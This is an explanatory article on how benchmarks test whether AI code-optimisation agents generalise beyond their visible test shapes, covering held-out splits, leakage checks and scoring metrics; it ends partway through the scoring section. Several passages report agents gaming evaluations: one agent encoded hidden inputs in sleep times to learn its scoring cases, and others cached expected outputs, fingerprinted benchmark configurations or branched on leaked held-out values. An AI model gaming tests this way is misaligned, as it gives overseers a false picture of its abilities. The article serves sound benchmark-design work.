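# Testing whether AI agents that optimise code generalise to unseen shapes and task families

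## Code-optimisation tasks and what counts as generalisation

Code optimisation means rewriting a program to give the same results in less time. AI agents now do some of this work. These agents are language models with tools for editing files, running commands and reading the output. Benchmarks score them by speedup, which is the running time of a reference program (the baseline) divided by that of the optimised program. A speedup of 2 means the optimised program takes half the time, and a value below 1 means the agent made it slower. Any benchmark sets a limited number of tasks and times each program on a handful of inputs. Studies of generalisation test how far an agent's score holds for other inputs and tasks.

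### Kernels, shapes and hardware

Most of the research concerns kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU runs thousands of small calculations at once, and whoever writes the kernel decides how to divide the work. The announcement of *KernelBench*, a Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab benchmark described below, includes a kernel, written by a language model, that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread (one strand of calculation) works out its own position in the lists and adds one pair. Threads start in blocks of 256, so a list of 1,000 numbers gets four blocks, or 1,024 threads, leaving 24 spare. One line of code lets a thread act only if its position lies inside the list. Without that line, the kernel would still work for a list of 1,024 numbers, but for a list of 1,000 the spare threads would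 write past the end.

Speed depends on shape (the dimensions of the input) in less obvious ways. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains that a GPU computes a matrix product by cutting the output into rectangular tiles and giving each tile to a block of threads. A tile at the edge takes as much computation as a full one, even if most of it is empty. With tiles 128 columns wide, going from 128 to 136 columns adds a second tile to every row of tiles, and only 6.25% of that second tile is used. Speed also depends on the number of processors on the chip. An NVIDIA A100 has 108, so in one of the guide's examples 108 tiles finish in a single round, whereas 117 tiles need another round for the last nine and take about twice as long. The sizes that cause this slowdown vary with the hardware. Colfax Research points out that on a version of the later H100 with 114 processors,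 115 units of work need as many rounds as 228.

Memory alignment also affects speed. Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2023) made a small language model run about 25% faster by enlarging its vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304, the nearest multiple of 64. The extra entries are useless, but the calculation runs on a better kernel at the new size. Shape can also change what limits the speed. NVIDIA calculates that on its V100 chip, multiplying an 8192 × 8192 matrix by an 8192 × 128 one is limited by memory, while multiplying two 8192 × 8192 matrices is limited by arithmetic. NVIDIA's own library holds several tilings and chooses among them by size. An agent that tunes a kernel on three sizes may write only one tiling.

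### The optimisation loop and the usual test

Agents work by trial and error. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 196 GPU tasks from the chipmaker AMD, includes an abridged session in which the coding agent Claude Code speeds up a kernel from a language model's mixture-of-experts layer, the part that routes each token to a few specialised subnetworks. The agent reads the source, compiles it, confirms that all five test cases pass and records their times, 0.342 milliseconds for the first. It then enlarges the tiles. The code compiles, but one test case exceeds the permitted error, so the agent reverts part of the change. The tests pass again, and the first case now takes 0.298 milliseconds. Next, the agent tries to fetch data in advance, but this overflows the chip's fast local memory and the code fails to compile. It fixes this with a smaller tile and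 gains another 5%. The session ends with an average speedup of 1.23 over the five shapes.

Much of an agent's success comes from feedback. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model DeepSeek-R1 its compiler errors, test results and timing profiles over ten attempts. The share of tasks chaining three to six operations for which it wrote correct code that ran faster than the baseline rose from 36% to 72%. Feedback also creates the generalisation problem, because each round of revision pushes the code towards whatever scores well on the visible test cases.

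Scoring usually follows the same sequence as the session and is run by the benchmark's own scripts. Younesian and colleagues compile the finished kernel, compare its output with a reference if it compiles, and time it only if the output matches within a set tolerance, so an incorrect kernel earns no speedup. The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Average speedups in their study ranged from 3.74 to 6.89 where agents replaced ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and from 1.59 to 2.13 where agents started from kernels in Triton, a language whose compiler already does part of the tuning.

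### KernelBench and fast_p

KernelBench (February 2025) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its 250 tasks fall into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse into one kernel, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies a PyTorch program and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. The model must write a faster replacement. KernelBench compares the two programs' outputs on five sets of these inputs, then times both programs on the same shape.

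They summarise the results in one measure, fast_p, the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and has a speedup above a threshold p:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \text{ and } \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

N is the number of tasks, and the term inside the sum is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Raising p makes the benchmark harder while keeping the tasks the same. Suppose an agent writes correct code for seven out of ten tasks, and that code is faster than the baseline on four of them and more than twice as fast on one. Then fast_0 is 70%, fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 10%.

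In early 2025 the best models, given one attempt, beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. That figure is now out of date. A comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that one optimisation system, STARK, produced correct and faster code on every Level 2 task, and that another, QiMeng-Kernel, produced correct code on 99% of them and faster code on 86% on an H100.

Near-perfect scores of this kind don't show whether an agent generalises, because KernelBench was not designed to measure that. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a trade-off between specialised kernels, which can be very fast on particular shapes, and general ones, which may give up peak speed. It wanted to produce specialised kernels cheaply, so it checked correctness only on the specified shapes. It also chose not to divide the tasks into training and test sets. The lab's later revision, *KernelBench v0.1*,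 enlarged the shapes in dozens of tasks, because they had been so small that the fixed time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the calculation time and hide the difference between good and bad code. In one case, the change increased the running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### Two kinds of generalisation and a ladder of novelty

Generalisation can refer to the program or to the agent that wrote it. A program generalises if it stays correct and fast on inputs that the agent could not test while writing it. An agent generalises if it produces good programs for kinds of task on which nobody trained, tuned or selected it. The two can differ. One agent might write brittle kernels for familiar and new operations alike. Another might write robust matrix products but be unable to write good convolutions (the sliding-window operations common in image models).

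Agent generalisation matters more now that agents have begun to carry experience from task to task. *KLineage* (2026) surveys several that do, including AdaExplore, which turns its failures into written rules. Re-testing a finished kernel cannot show whether a rule learnt on one operation helps or hinders work on another.

It helps to sort tests by what they change. The rungs below run roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

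| What is new | Question | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Random data in the same shape | Does the code compute the operation for numbers it has not met? | Finished program |
| Shape | Does the code stay correct and fast when the dimensions change? | Finished program |
| Parameter regime, such as another number format | Do the code's shortcuts survive a change in the settings of the operation? | Finished program |
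| Operator family | Can the agent optimise a kind of operation that played no part in its preparation? | Agent |
| Codebase | Can the agent find and change slow code inside an unfamiliar library? | Agent |
| Machine | Does the code stay fast on another chip, or can the agent retune it there? | Either |

Fresh random data is the weakest test, and KernelBench included it from the start. Five draws from one normal distribution can miss numerical faults that appear only on skewed or extreme values, so version 0.1 added an option to draw from several other distributions. For some tasks, no choice of random data can catch a program that ignores its input. The average of a softmax (a function that turns scores into proportions summing to 1), for example, does not depend on the input values, so a program that always returns that constant will pass.

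Testing code on new shapes and parameters exposes hidden assumptions. Younesian and colleagues describe a kernel for counting tokens per expert that worked on every visible case but failed on a new one. It needed the number of experts to be a power of two, which was true of all the visible cases. Another kernel passed its tests in a 16-bit number format but failed in an 8-bit one, where its rounding errors exceeded the tolerance.

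From the operator family upwards, the finished program itself can't be tested for generalisation, because a softmax kernel can't be run on a convolution. The early KernelBench results contain a failure at this level. With 100 attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3 raised its Level 2 success from 4% to 37%, but it never produced a correct program for any of a group of 34 convolution variants. An average over all tasks would have hidden that. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) argues that success on the operations inside language models may be recall, because so many optimised versions are public, and that sparse or scientific kernels are a better test. The suspicion is reasonable, but a poor score on an unusual operation could also mean that the operation is harder.

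KernelBench's announcement included 20 "aspirational" tasks that test agents on a new codebase by requiring them to read and modify the Hugging Face library of language models, but it gave no baseline results. Generalisation to new hardware was easier to test. Ouyang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1's Level 2 kernels on two GPUs, and 36% beat PyTorch on one and 47% on the other. Because PyTorch's speed also depends on the chip, a kernel can look better on a machine it wasn't tuned for. Kernels written by human experts can also transfer poorly. FlashAttention-2 makes 47% poorer use of an H100 than of the older A100, and its successor for the H100 uses an entirely different algorithm.

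Higher levels of generalisation are not always harder to achieve. Adding one column to a matrix can break a program that would have run on a new chip without trouble.

### A kernel tuned for 256, 512 and 1024

In an invented example, an agent must speed up the multiplication of two n × n matrices, and its visible test cases are n = 256, 512 and 1024. All three are multiples of 128, so the agent writes a fast routine that works in 128 × 128 tiles and has no code for partly filled tiles. For other sizes it adds a simple fallback, which it never needs to time. To compute each entry of the result, the fallback multiplies eight pairs of numbers per step along a row and a column, and it runs for n/8 steps, rounded down.

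Say that the fast routine runs at twice the baseline's speed on all three visible sizes. The benchmark records a speedup of 2.

At n = 1000 the program uses the fallback, because 1000 is not a multiple of 128. The result is correct, since 1000 is a multiple of 8, but the code might well run at half the baseline's speed, a speedup of 0.5. Most of this slowdown is avoidable on the same hardware, because padding the matrices with zeros up to 1024 would have kept them on the fast routine with only about 7% more arithmetic.

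At n = 1001 the division leaves a remainder. The fallback still takes 125 steps, so for each of the roughly one million entries it adds up only the first 1,000 of the 1,001 products. Comparing the output with the reference at that size would expose the error, but the visible tests never do this. The same program therefore counts towards both fast_0 and fast_1 at 1024, only fast_0 at 1000, and neither at 1001.

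We can't tell from this whether the agent could have done better. It might have written the padding quickly if it had been told that n could be any whole number.

### Specialisation and overfitting

It also does not show that the agent did anything wrong. If the kernel will only run in a neural network whose matrices are always 1024 × 1024, its flaws at other sizes will never matter, and fixing them would waste time. Exploiting a deployed shape that is known and fixed is legitimate specialisation. Karpathy's padded vocabulary is another example. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) builds its benchmark on such knowledge, using 30 operators in 440 shapes taken from the records of a working cluster. An agent that tunes for exactly those shapes is doing its job. The job is hard even with the shapes known, and the six agents tested reached at most about 10% of the roofline,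 the highest speed that the hardware allows.

The same behaviour counts as overfitting when the task calls for general code, because the agent has delivered code that is good only on the cases it could test. Whether an agent has overfitted therefore depends on the wording of the task as much as on the program, and the wording is often vague. The sample prompt that Younesian and colleagues print requires the agent to preserve the function's interface and match the reference output, but sets no limit on the sizes that callers may use. On a strict reading, the code has to work wherever the original did. This reading seems better when the agent starts from a working general program, because a user who swaps in the new version will expect it to accept the old inputs, although it could be argued that the visible test cases are the only specification anyone wrote down. That objection is right for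 KernelBench, where the task itself prescribes the exact input. Later studies that re-test KernelBench programs under stricter checks thus measure how useful the code is elsewhere, which is worth knowing, but a failure at another shape does not show that the agent broke the rules.

How a specialised program fails also matters. One kernel in the AMD study ran 28.9 times as fast as its reference on the visible shapes but stopped with an error when the input had 37 channels, because the agent had reserved memory for only 32. That is much less harmful than the failure of the invented kernel above, which returns a plausible matrix of wrong numbers.

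Some practices are unacceptable under either reading. *LLM4LLM* warns of one, in which programs store the expected outputs of a fixed test and skip the calculation. Another is fingerprinting, in which the code's quality depends on recognising the benchmark's own configurations.

### Speedups as evidence about AI research

AI developers have used these numbers to judge whether their models could automate AI research. Anthropic included a kernel-optimisation task in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, because, it said, the skill matters for accelerating the development of frontier models. It converted speedups into hours of expert work: a 4-times speedup counted as about one hour, 200 times as about eight and 300 times as about forty. Opus 4.6 reached 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that surrounds a model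 and runs its tools, and 427 times with an experimental one. An automated review found that the model had consistently broken the task's rules in two subtasks of a kernel evaluation. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported a speedup of 430.93 times for Claude Mythos 5 in that model's system card.

The conversion into hours treats the best speedup on one hard task as a sign of what the model could do for a research team, whose next kernel will probably be a different operation in a different shape. This assumes that the agent generalises, which a single task cannot establish. The measurement was also less stable than its decimal places suggest. In a companion task on training a small language model, Anthropic discovered that the speedups had varied with the processor each run received. When the processor was fixed, Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 42.42 to 60.81.

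Anthropic no longer relies on the kernel task, mainly because recent models have passed its human thresholds. By the time of its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had stopped running the automated suite. Such assessments still include speed tests. METR, an outside evaluator, gave the same model a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. But the largest factor in Anthropic's judgement was how the model performed in its researchers' daily work, where nobody had fixed the inputs in advance.

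## How held-out shapes and task families are built

Benchmark designers first sort the tasks into families and choose whether to hold back shapes, single tasks or whole families from the agent. They then draw the test configurations, hide them and decide when to score the agent on them. An early mistake undermines the later steps. For example, if the agent has already practised a test family under another name, hiding the shapes doesn't make that family unseen.

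### Three ways to define a family

Tasks belong to the same family if solving one helps with the others. Designers can't tell this from a list of tasks, so they group tasks by features they can observe.

Tasks are usually grouped into families by operator. Younesian and colleagues, for example, label theirs as activations, attention, normalisation, loss functions and so on. These labels are quick to apply, but operators with different names can need similar optimisations. Softmax and layer normalisation compute different things, yet both collect totals along each row and then rescale the row, so most of a fast kernel for one can be reused for the other. Younesian and colleagues sensibly put both under normalisation. A single operator can also pose different optimisation problems. The mixture-of-experts operator in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* is limited by memory when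 a model generates a single token, but by arithmetic when the model processes a large batch of prompts.

Designers can group tasks by algorithmic pattern rather than by name. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) collects 722 kernels: 262 short loops that test compiler-style reasoning, 179 pieces of scientific software, and 281 machine-learning operators and models. It sorts the scientific kernels by the thirteen "Berkeley dwarfs", patterns of calculation and data movement that recur across very different programs.

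| Dwarf | What such programs do | Kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Structured grids | Update each point of a regular grid from its neighbours | 52 |
| Dense linear algebra | Multiply and factorise full matrices | 41 |
| Sparse linear algebra | Do the same for matrices that are mostly zeros | 20 |
| Map-reduce | Process items separately, then combine the results | 14 |
| Spectral methods | Convert data to frequencies and back | 11 |
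| N-body methods | Add up interactions between particles | 10 |
| Unstructured grids | Update points on an irregular mesh | 9 |
| Finite-state machines | Step from state to state as input arrives | 7 |
| Dynamic programming | Build a solution from those of smaller subproblems | 5 |
| Graph traversal | Follow links between nodes | 4 |
| Backtracking and branch-and-bound | Search by trying and discarding options | 2 |
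| Combinational logic | Apply logical operations to bits | 2 |
| Graphical models | Calculate probabilities over linked variables | 2 |

The groups vary widely in size. Holding out structured grids would remove 29% of the scientific kernels, while holding out graphical models would give a test set of only two tasks. The groups are also broad, since a simple smoothing step and the cloud physics of a weather model can both be structured grids. *KernelBenchX* (2026) also sorts its 176 tasks by computational structure, but into 15 smaller categories. One of these, Fusion, collects tasks that combine several operations, so a matrix product followed by an activation could be in a different category from plain matrix products.

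Grouping tasks by where their code comes from is the easiest method. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) takes 110 operators from ATen, PyTorch's core library, 50 from vLLM, a program for serving language models, and 50 from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for linear algebra. The three sources differ in their interfaces, in how much the prompt reveals and in how fast the baseline is. But all three contain matrix multiplication, so an agent that practised on ATen and was tested on cuBLAS would face new function names and a baseline that is much harder to beat, but the same central operation. *FastKernels* (2026) breaks whole neural networks down into kernels with their real dimensions. Its tasks could be grouped by model, which would help a company predict how an agent will handle the next model it deploys. This grouping would be a poor test of new operations, because most language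 models share attention and matrix products.

Of the three, grouping tasks by pattern is the best starting point for testing whether agents generalise, with corrections by hand where a pattern is too broad. Grouping by source suits the narrower question of whether an agent can work in an unfamiliar codebase.

### Near-duplicates and the unit to hold out

Benchmarks often count variants of one operation as separate tasks. Zang and colleagues derive 14 of their cuBLAS tasks from general matrix multiplication by varying the number format, batching and index width. They also count `add` and `add_`, which differ in whether the result overwrites the input, as two tasks. Holding out a random fifth of the 210 tasks would put matrix-multiplication variants on both sides of the split about 96% of the time.

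Dividing by category can fail in the same way. Younesian and colleagues use the same 24 operators twice, once for speeding up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's GPU language, and once for writing that kernel from a PyTorch description. An agent that practised on either category would already have seen every operator in the other. In HPCAgent-Bench, nine of the 20 tasks that run on several GPUs are distributed versions of KernelBench models, which its corpus also draws on for single-GPU tasks.

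Fused operations are harder to separate into training and test sets. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write kernels, using 180 of KernelBench's tasks. The researchers held out 20 other KernelBench tasks for testing and built 80 new ones by KernelBench's recipe, which joins one operation that takes a lot of computation to between two and five that take little. A language model wrote each new program, and the researchers rejected it if KernelBench already contained the same sequence of operations. Under this rule, a matrix product followed by a ReLU and a scaling step can be a training task while a matrix product followed by a GELU and a sum is a test task. (ReLU and GELU are simple functions applied to each number.) In both programs, the multiplication is likely to take most of the time and offer most of the opportunities for speedup. The test set therefore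 measures how well the model handles new combinations of familiar operations, but gives little evidence of how well it handles new families.

*Gym-Anything* (2026), a project that turns ordinary software into test environments for agents, has a stricter rule for splitting its more than 10,000 tasks. A language model first rates the similarity of every pair of tasks within the same software. Two tasks count as "very similar", for example, if knowing how to do one would directly help with the other. The designers then link every highly similar pair and put each connected group of tasks entirely in either training or testing. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three stay together, even if A and C look unrelated.

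Linking all fused-kernel tasks that share any operation would join nearly all of KernelBench's Level 2 into one group, because the same few activations and additions recur throughout it. It is better to link tasks by the operation that takes the most computation. Baronio and colleagues list seven such operations, all of them matrix products or convolutions. A set of tasks built from their list has at most two families to hold out, and perhaps only one, since programmers often compute a convolution as a matrix product. No splitting rule can create more families, so the designers have to add other kinds of task.

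Once the task families are defined, designers can hold out shapes to test whether a program generalises, or whole families to test whether an agent does. A middle option is to give the agent new tasks from a familiar family, which tests whether it can reuse what it learnt there.

### Generating the configurations

AgentKernelArena has eight unseen configurations for each of its 196 tasks, 1,568 in all, from six categories. The table's last column gives a typical fault that each category can expose.

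| Category | Examples in AgentKernelArena | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A batch of 1; a dimension equal to the kernel's block size | Code that assumes there is more than one item or block |
| Scale-up | The main dimension at least two to four times larger | Memory reserved for the largest visible case only |
| Scale-down | Dimensions two to four times smaller | Tiles larger than the input |
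| Alignment stress | 37, 131 or 4003, all prime numbers | No code for partly filled tiles |
| Asymmetric | 1 × 65,536 | Work divided along the short side, so most of the GPU sits idle |
| Production-realistic | Shapes from real transformer models | Tuning that pays off only on artificial sizes |

Each task has eight cases across six categories, so most categories get only one case. A category's failure rate therefore means little until it is averaged over many tasks.

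Younesian and colleagues generated the cases with a coding agent, Cursor Agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on its high setting, which read each kernel's source and existing tests before proposing new shapes. They describe this setup as distinct from the agents they evaluated, but their list of tested agents includes it. Generation was a separate run, so the tested agent did not see the generated cases. However, a model may cover the same awkward sizes in both roles. If it includes prime dimensions in its tests, it probably also handles them in its kernels, and any case it omits from the tests may go unhandled in the kernels too. The same agent and model did well on the unseen cases, which is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it.

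A random sampler avoids the overlap. In HPCAgent-Bench, each kernel has a file that declares the permitted range of every size and any constraints between sizes. The software draws sizes from those ranges and fills the arrays with numbers from uniform, normal and lognormal distributions in turn. Some kernels have their own generator because they work only on special inputs, such as matrices with a particular mathematical property. However, random sampling gives no extra weight to awkward sizes. If the batch size can range from 1 to 4096, a uniform draw will almost never produce a batch of 1. Drawing at random within each of AgentKernelArena's categories would combine the two methods.

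The range also determines how new the held-out cases are. HPCAgent-Bench draws its practice and final inputs separately but from the same ranges, which tests whether a program works throughout its declared domain. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) instead tests agents outside the training ranges. Its agents do not optimise code but design instruments that steer neutron beams, and a physics simulator grades the designs. In every held-out case, at least one of the given parameters comes from an interval that does not overlap the training interval. An equivalent rule for kernels might use widths up to 4096 for practice and widths from 5000 to 8000 for the test. An agent could fail such a test and still produce code that works well everywhere its users need it, so the rule suits tasks whose stated goal is general code.

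### Hiding the cases and choosing when to score

HPCAgent-Bench uses two secret seeds to separate an agent's feedback from its final grade. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and the same seed always produces the same cases from that generator. While the agent works, it can send its program to a scoring tool, which tests the program on inputs drawn from the first seed and returns only a speedup. For the final grade, the benchmark draws fresh inputs from the second seed. An automatic check confirms that the software image the agent runs in contains neither seed.

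One agent, running the model Qwen3.8-27B, tried to discover the inputs it was being scored on. Its task was to optimise a loop whose structure depends on a number K, and the scoring tool hid both K and the input size. The agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from these two values, so that it could work them out from the reported speedup. It gained nothing, because the final grade used different inputs. If the scoring tool and the final grade had used the same seed, the agent would have been tuning its code for the cases that decided its grade.

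The benchmark's operators also choose how often an agent may request a score or make a submission. They can allow unlimited scoring and unlimited submissions, unlimited scoring and one submission, or one submission with no scoring. Budanaz and colleagues recommend unlimited scoring and one submission for comparing agents. Removing the scoring tool would hide more from the agents, but it also slowed their code, so the test would no longer resemble normal work. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), a study of 22 kernel tasks on Apple hardware, gives the search detailed feedback on the visible configurations and scores one held-out configuration once, after the search ends.

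Prompts and task descriptions can reveal test cases. A model given a whole KernelBench task file can read the exact dimensions of the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) removed those inputs from the prompts of four tasks on which models had cheated, and all four cheats disappeared. It did not do this for the whole benchmark because each task would need a handwritten description of the permitted shapes to tell the model what to build. Gallego found that three of the twelve specifications for the cryptographic tasks named the held-out configuration. One stated that the held-out case used SHAKE128, a standard hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning program had a special branch for it. In a controlled experiment described in a later section, such branches disappeared when Gallego deleted the disclosures.

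Designers also choose whether to publish the generator or the cases. Younesian and colleagues release their generation script but withhold the cases. Anyone can inspect the method and make new cases, but outsiders can't recheck the published scores on the original cases. Because a language model proposes the shapes, a second run may also produce an easier or harder set. With a seeded sampler, designers can publish the seed after a round of testing so that others can reproduce the scores, then choose a new seed for the next round.

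Agents can exploit regularities in a public input generator. One HPCAgent-Bench task asks for the first number in a list that exceeds a threshold. The public generator always placed the only such number between 40% and 70% of the way through the list. Twelve final programs searched that stretch first and returned any match they found there, which is wrong if an earlier number also qualifies. A second, hidden generator that always includes an earlier match exposed the fault. Secret seeds for the public generator would not have exposed it, because every list it produced had its only match in that stretch.

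### Values that an agent can guess

Secrecy protects a held-out value only if the agent can't guess it. Many parameters come from short, public lists of standard values. For example, the encryption standard Kyber uses arithmetic modulo 3329, and the related standard Dilithium uses 8380417. An agent that sees Kyber's modulus in its visible cases can add a separate branch for Dilithium's from general knowledge. In Gallego's study, models wrote a special branch for a 256-bit hash width even when nothing in the task mentioned it, because that width is standard. A good result on such a case shows that the model knows the standard values, but the code may still be slow for every other value. Gallego recommends treating all such parameters as already compromised and supports this rule with a proof, which a later section covers.

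There is no official list of sizes, but programmers use powers of two so often that these effectively form one. GPT-5.5's best program for a physics simulation called the Ising model had separate branches for grids of width 256, 1024 and 2048. At Gallego's held-out width of 1536, which no branch covered, the program fell back on untuned code. Another of its programs, for fluid flow, did the same at a held-out width of 192. Gallego reports that these tests worked only because neither held-out width is a power of two.

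Even so, 192 and 1536 are both multiples of 64, so they avoid the sizes an agent would guess but don't test awkward alignment. Agents can also prepare for a fixed list of odd sizes once it has been published, as 37, 131 and 4003 now have been. A random draw from a wide range is safer. If 4,000 widths are equally likely, a program with special branches for ten of them has a 1 in 400 chance of covering the width drawn. Other properties, such as the statistical distribution of the data, are hard to guess or to recognise without much computation. Gallego's agents wrote no branches for the distribution, although two of them chose methods that suited the visible one and lost most of their advantage on another.

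### Checking for leaks

A well-designed split can still leak if training tasks copy test tasks. *CalibForge* (2026), a system that generates training tasks for command-line agents, compares each new task with three test benchmarks. It rejects a task that shares any run of 14 words with a test instruction. It then breaks each text into overlapping five-word pieces and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct pieces two texts share divided by the number of distinct pieces in both combined. It flags a task if the similarity reaches 0.30 for instructions or 0.45 for test code. Before the comparison, it replaces every number with a placeholder. This would be especially useful for kernels, because tasks that differ only in shape would become identical. It also looks for shared test functions and for tasks from the same high-risk family.

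These filters compare wording, so they can miss a task that has been reworded. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) applied published filters to pairs of programming problems that ask for the same thing in different words and found that the filters removed few of them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate among its 100 closest matches in each training dataset. The filters would probably miss duplicate kernel tasks too, because "sum each row" and "multiply by a vector of ones" describe the same operation with no words in common. Besides filtering text, designers need to label each task's underlying operation and have someone read the closest pairs.

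Leaks can also come through the agent's tools. The simulator that NeutronGym uses ships with example files of published instruments, and in a pilot run agents fetched the reference design in four of seven attempts, using only permitted tools. A kernel agent could do the same on a machine with vLLM installed. Zang and colleagues therefore scan each program for calls to the libraries it is supposed to replace.

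Faulty tasks must be removed before the split, or they will count as successes on both sides of it. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) discards KernelBench tasks whose output barely changes (standard deviation below 0.01) across different inputs and model weights. Among the tasks they borrowed, Budanaz and colleagues found 18 that a program could pass while ignoring its input. Fourteen of these came from KernelBench, and the stricter check in KernelBench-Verified did not catch them. The team also removed 27 duplicate KernelBench tasks, but only after running their experiments.

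### Making held-out cases neither trivial nor impossible

A held-out case measures generalisation only if a good answer exists and a poor one fails. In NeutronGym's first version, poor answers could pass. Agents had to beat a target for each instrument, which Ding and Do set relative to a deliberately undersized baseline. Untrained models passed 80% to 93% of one family's held-out instances, but almost any sensible design would have passed, so these high scores were not evidence of generalisation. Ding and Do now run a search on each instance, trying 30 random designs and then making small improvements, and set the target at 0.85 times the best result.

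Kernel benchmarks run the same risk when they measure speedup over naive code. If almost any rewrite doubles the speed, an agent that has learnt something general will score about the same as one that hasn't.

Ding and Do also test each family without a model. They try a single baseline answer on every instance, then simple rules that copy numbers from the prompt, then each instance's own solution on all the others. They reject a family if the baseline passes any instance, if a copying rule works, or if the upper 95% confidence bound on the best fixed answer's pass rate exceeds 20%. Four of the families they designed failed these tests. The tests cover only single answers, so they can miss a class of designs that works more often. In one family that passed, no fixed design solved more than about a tenth of the instances, but one broad class of designs solved a quarter.

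The third of these tests is easy to apply to kernels. The designers tune a kernel for each held-out shape and run it on the other shapes. If one kernel is about as fast on every shape as the kernel tuned for that shape, the shapes are interchangeable, and passing them is weak evidence of adaptation.

At the other extreme, a case can leave no room for improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro sped up a number-theoretic transform, a step in some cryptographic proofs, by 1.40 times on Gallego's visible sizes but by only 1.01 times on the held-out size, which was so large that both the original and the improved program moved data as fast as the chip allowed. In a wave simulation, both programs ran at 97% of the roofline on the held-out grid. Counting these two results as failures to generalise would be misleading, because no program could have succeeded. Shapes can also be so small that start-up time hides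 any progress, so Baronio and colleagues accepted a new task only if it ran for more than 0.1 milliseconds on an H200.

The original program may also fail on some unseen configurations, so Younesian and colleagues run the original kernel on all of them and set aside those it cannot handle. Large sizes can also make the correctness check unreliable, because rounding errors build up as a program adds more terms. If rounding alone could exceed the tolerance, Budanaz and colleagues mark the case as ungradeable instead of counting it as the agent's failure.

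### A worked split

Suppose a small benchmark has 12 families of six tasks each: matrix products, convolutions, attention, reductions, row normalisation, prefix sums, activations, sorting, gather-and-scatter operations, sparse matrix products, sequence alignment and Fourier transforms. The designers want to test an agent that first practises on some tasks and keeps notes.

The designers first group families that have the same slowest step. Attention and convolutions both rely on tiled matrix multiplication, so they join matrix products. Row normalisation joins reductions. Sparse products join gather-and-scatter because they spend much of their time fetching scattered values. The other five families each form their own group, which makes eight groups in total. All families in a group must be on the same side of the split. The designers draw three groups at random and hold out all four families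 in them: gather-and-scatter, sparse products, sequence alignment, and Fourier transforms.

The other eight families have 48 tasks, six in each. If the agent practised on all of them, the designers could compare its work on the held-out families only with its work on tasks it had already seen. They therefore hold back two tasks in each family and let the agent practise on the other four. Variants of one task, such as 16-bit and 32-bit versions, are either all held back or all used for practice.

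Each test task has five visible shapes, which the agent can time as often as it likes, and six held-out shapes, one from each of AgentKernelArena's categories. For a matrix product with visible sizes of 256, 512, 1024, 2048 and 4096, the held-out sizes, drawn with a secret seed, might include 1373 for alignment stress and 9300 for scale-up. For Fourier transforms, the designers allow only lengths with only small prime factors, such as 1920, and leave prime lengths for a separate task because they call for a different algorithm.

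| Part of the benchmark | Tasks | Visible test cases | Held-out test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in eight families | 32 | None (practice only) | None |
| New tasks in the same eight families | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| All tasks in the four held-out families | 24 | 120 | 144 |

Before the test, the designers run the original programs on all 240 held-out cases. They redraw any case that the original gets wrong or already runs close to the roofline. After the agent submits its programs, the designers score them once on the remaining cases.

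Reading across a row of the table shows how well the programs perform on new shapes. Reading down a column compares new tasks in practised families with tasks in unpractised ones. The column comparison is less conclusive because Fourier transforms may be harder to speed up than activations. The designers can check for this by running the same agent on the same 40 tasks without its practice or notes. If they revise the agent because it did badly on the four held-out families, those families are no longer held out, and testing the next version requires new ones.

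## How generalisation is scored and how certain the score is

After the final test, each program has correctness and running-time results for both the visible and the held-out configurations. A program can stay fast on new inputs but give wrong results, or stay correct but run more slowly, so no single number describes how well it generalises.

### Gap, conditional correctness and transfer rate

Younesian and colleagues measure lost speed with the generalisation gap, the relative fall in mean speedup from the visible to the held-out configurations:

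$$\Delta_g = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{visible}} - \bar{s}_{\text{held-out}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{visible}}}$$

If the mean speedup falls from 4 on the visible configurations to 3 on the held-out ones, the gap is 25%. A negative gap means that the program speeds up more on the held-out configurations. The gap is hard to interpret without the two speedups, because it divides the drop by the whole visible speedup, not just the improvement over the baseline. A program that falls from 1.10 to 1.00 loses all of its improvement, but its gap is 9%. One that falls from 10 to 5 has a gap of 50% and still runs five times as fast as the baseline.

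Younesian and colleagues measure correctness by running the original and the optimised program on the same held-out configurations. Each task then has one of four outcomes.

| | Optimised program passes | Optimised program fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original program passes** | Both pass | Regression |
| **Original program fails** | Improvement | Both fail |

Conditional correctness leaves out the bottom row:

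$$P(\text{optimised correct} \mid \text{original correct}) = \frac{\text{both pass}}{\text{both pass} + \text{regression}}$$

Suppose that 100 tasks produce 80 double passes, 10 regressions, 4 improvements and 6 double failures. The optimised programs pass 84 tasks, but conditional correctness is 80/90, or 89%, because it excludes the ten tasks that the original programs fail, including the four that the agent fixed.

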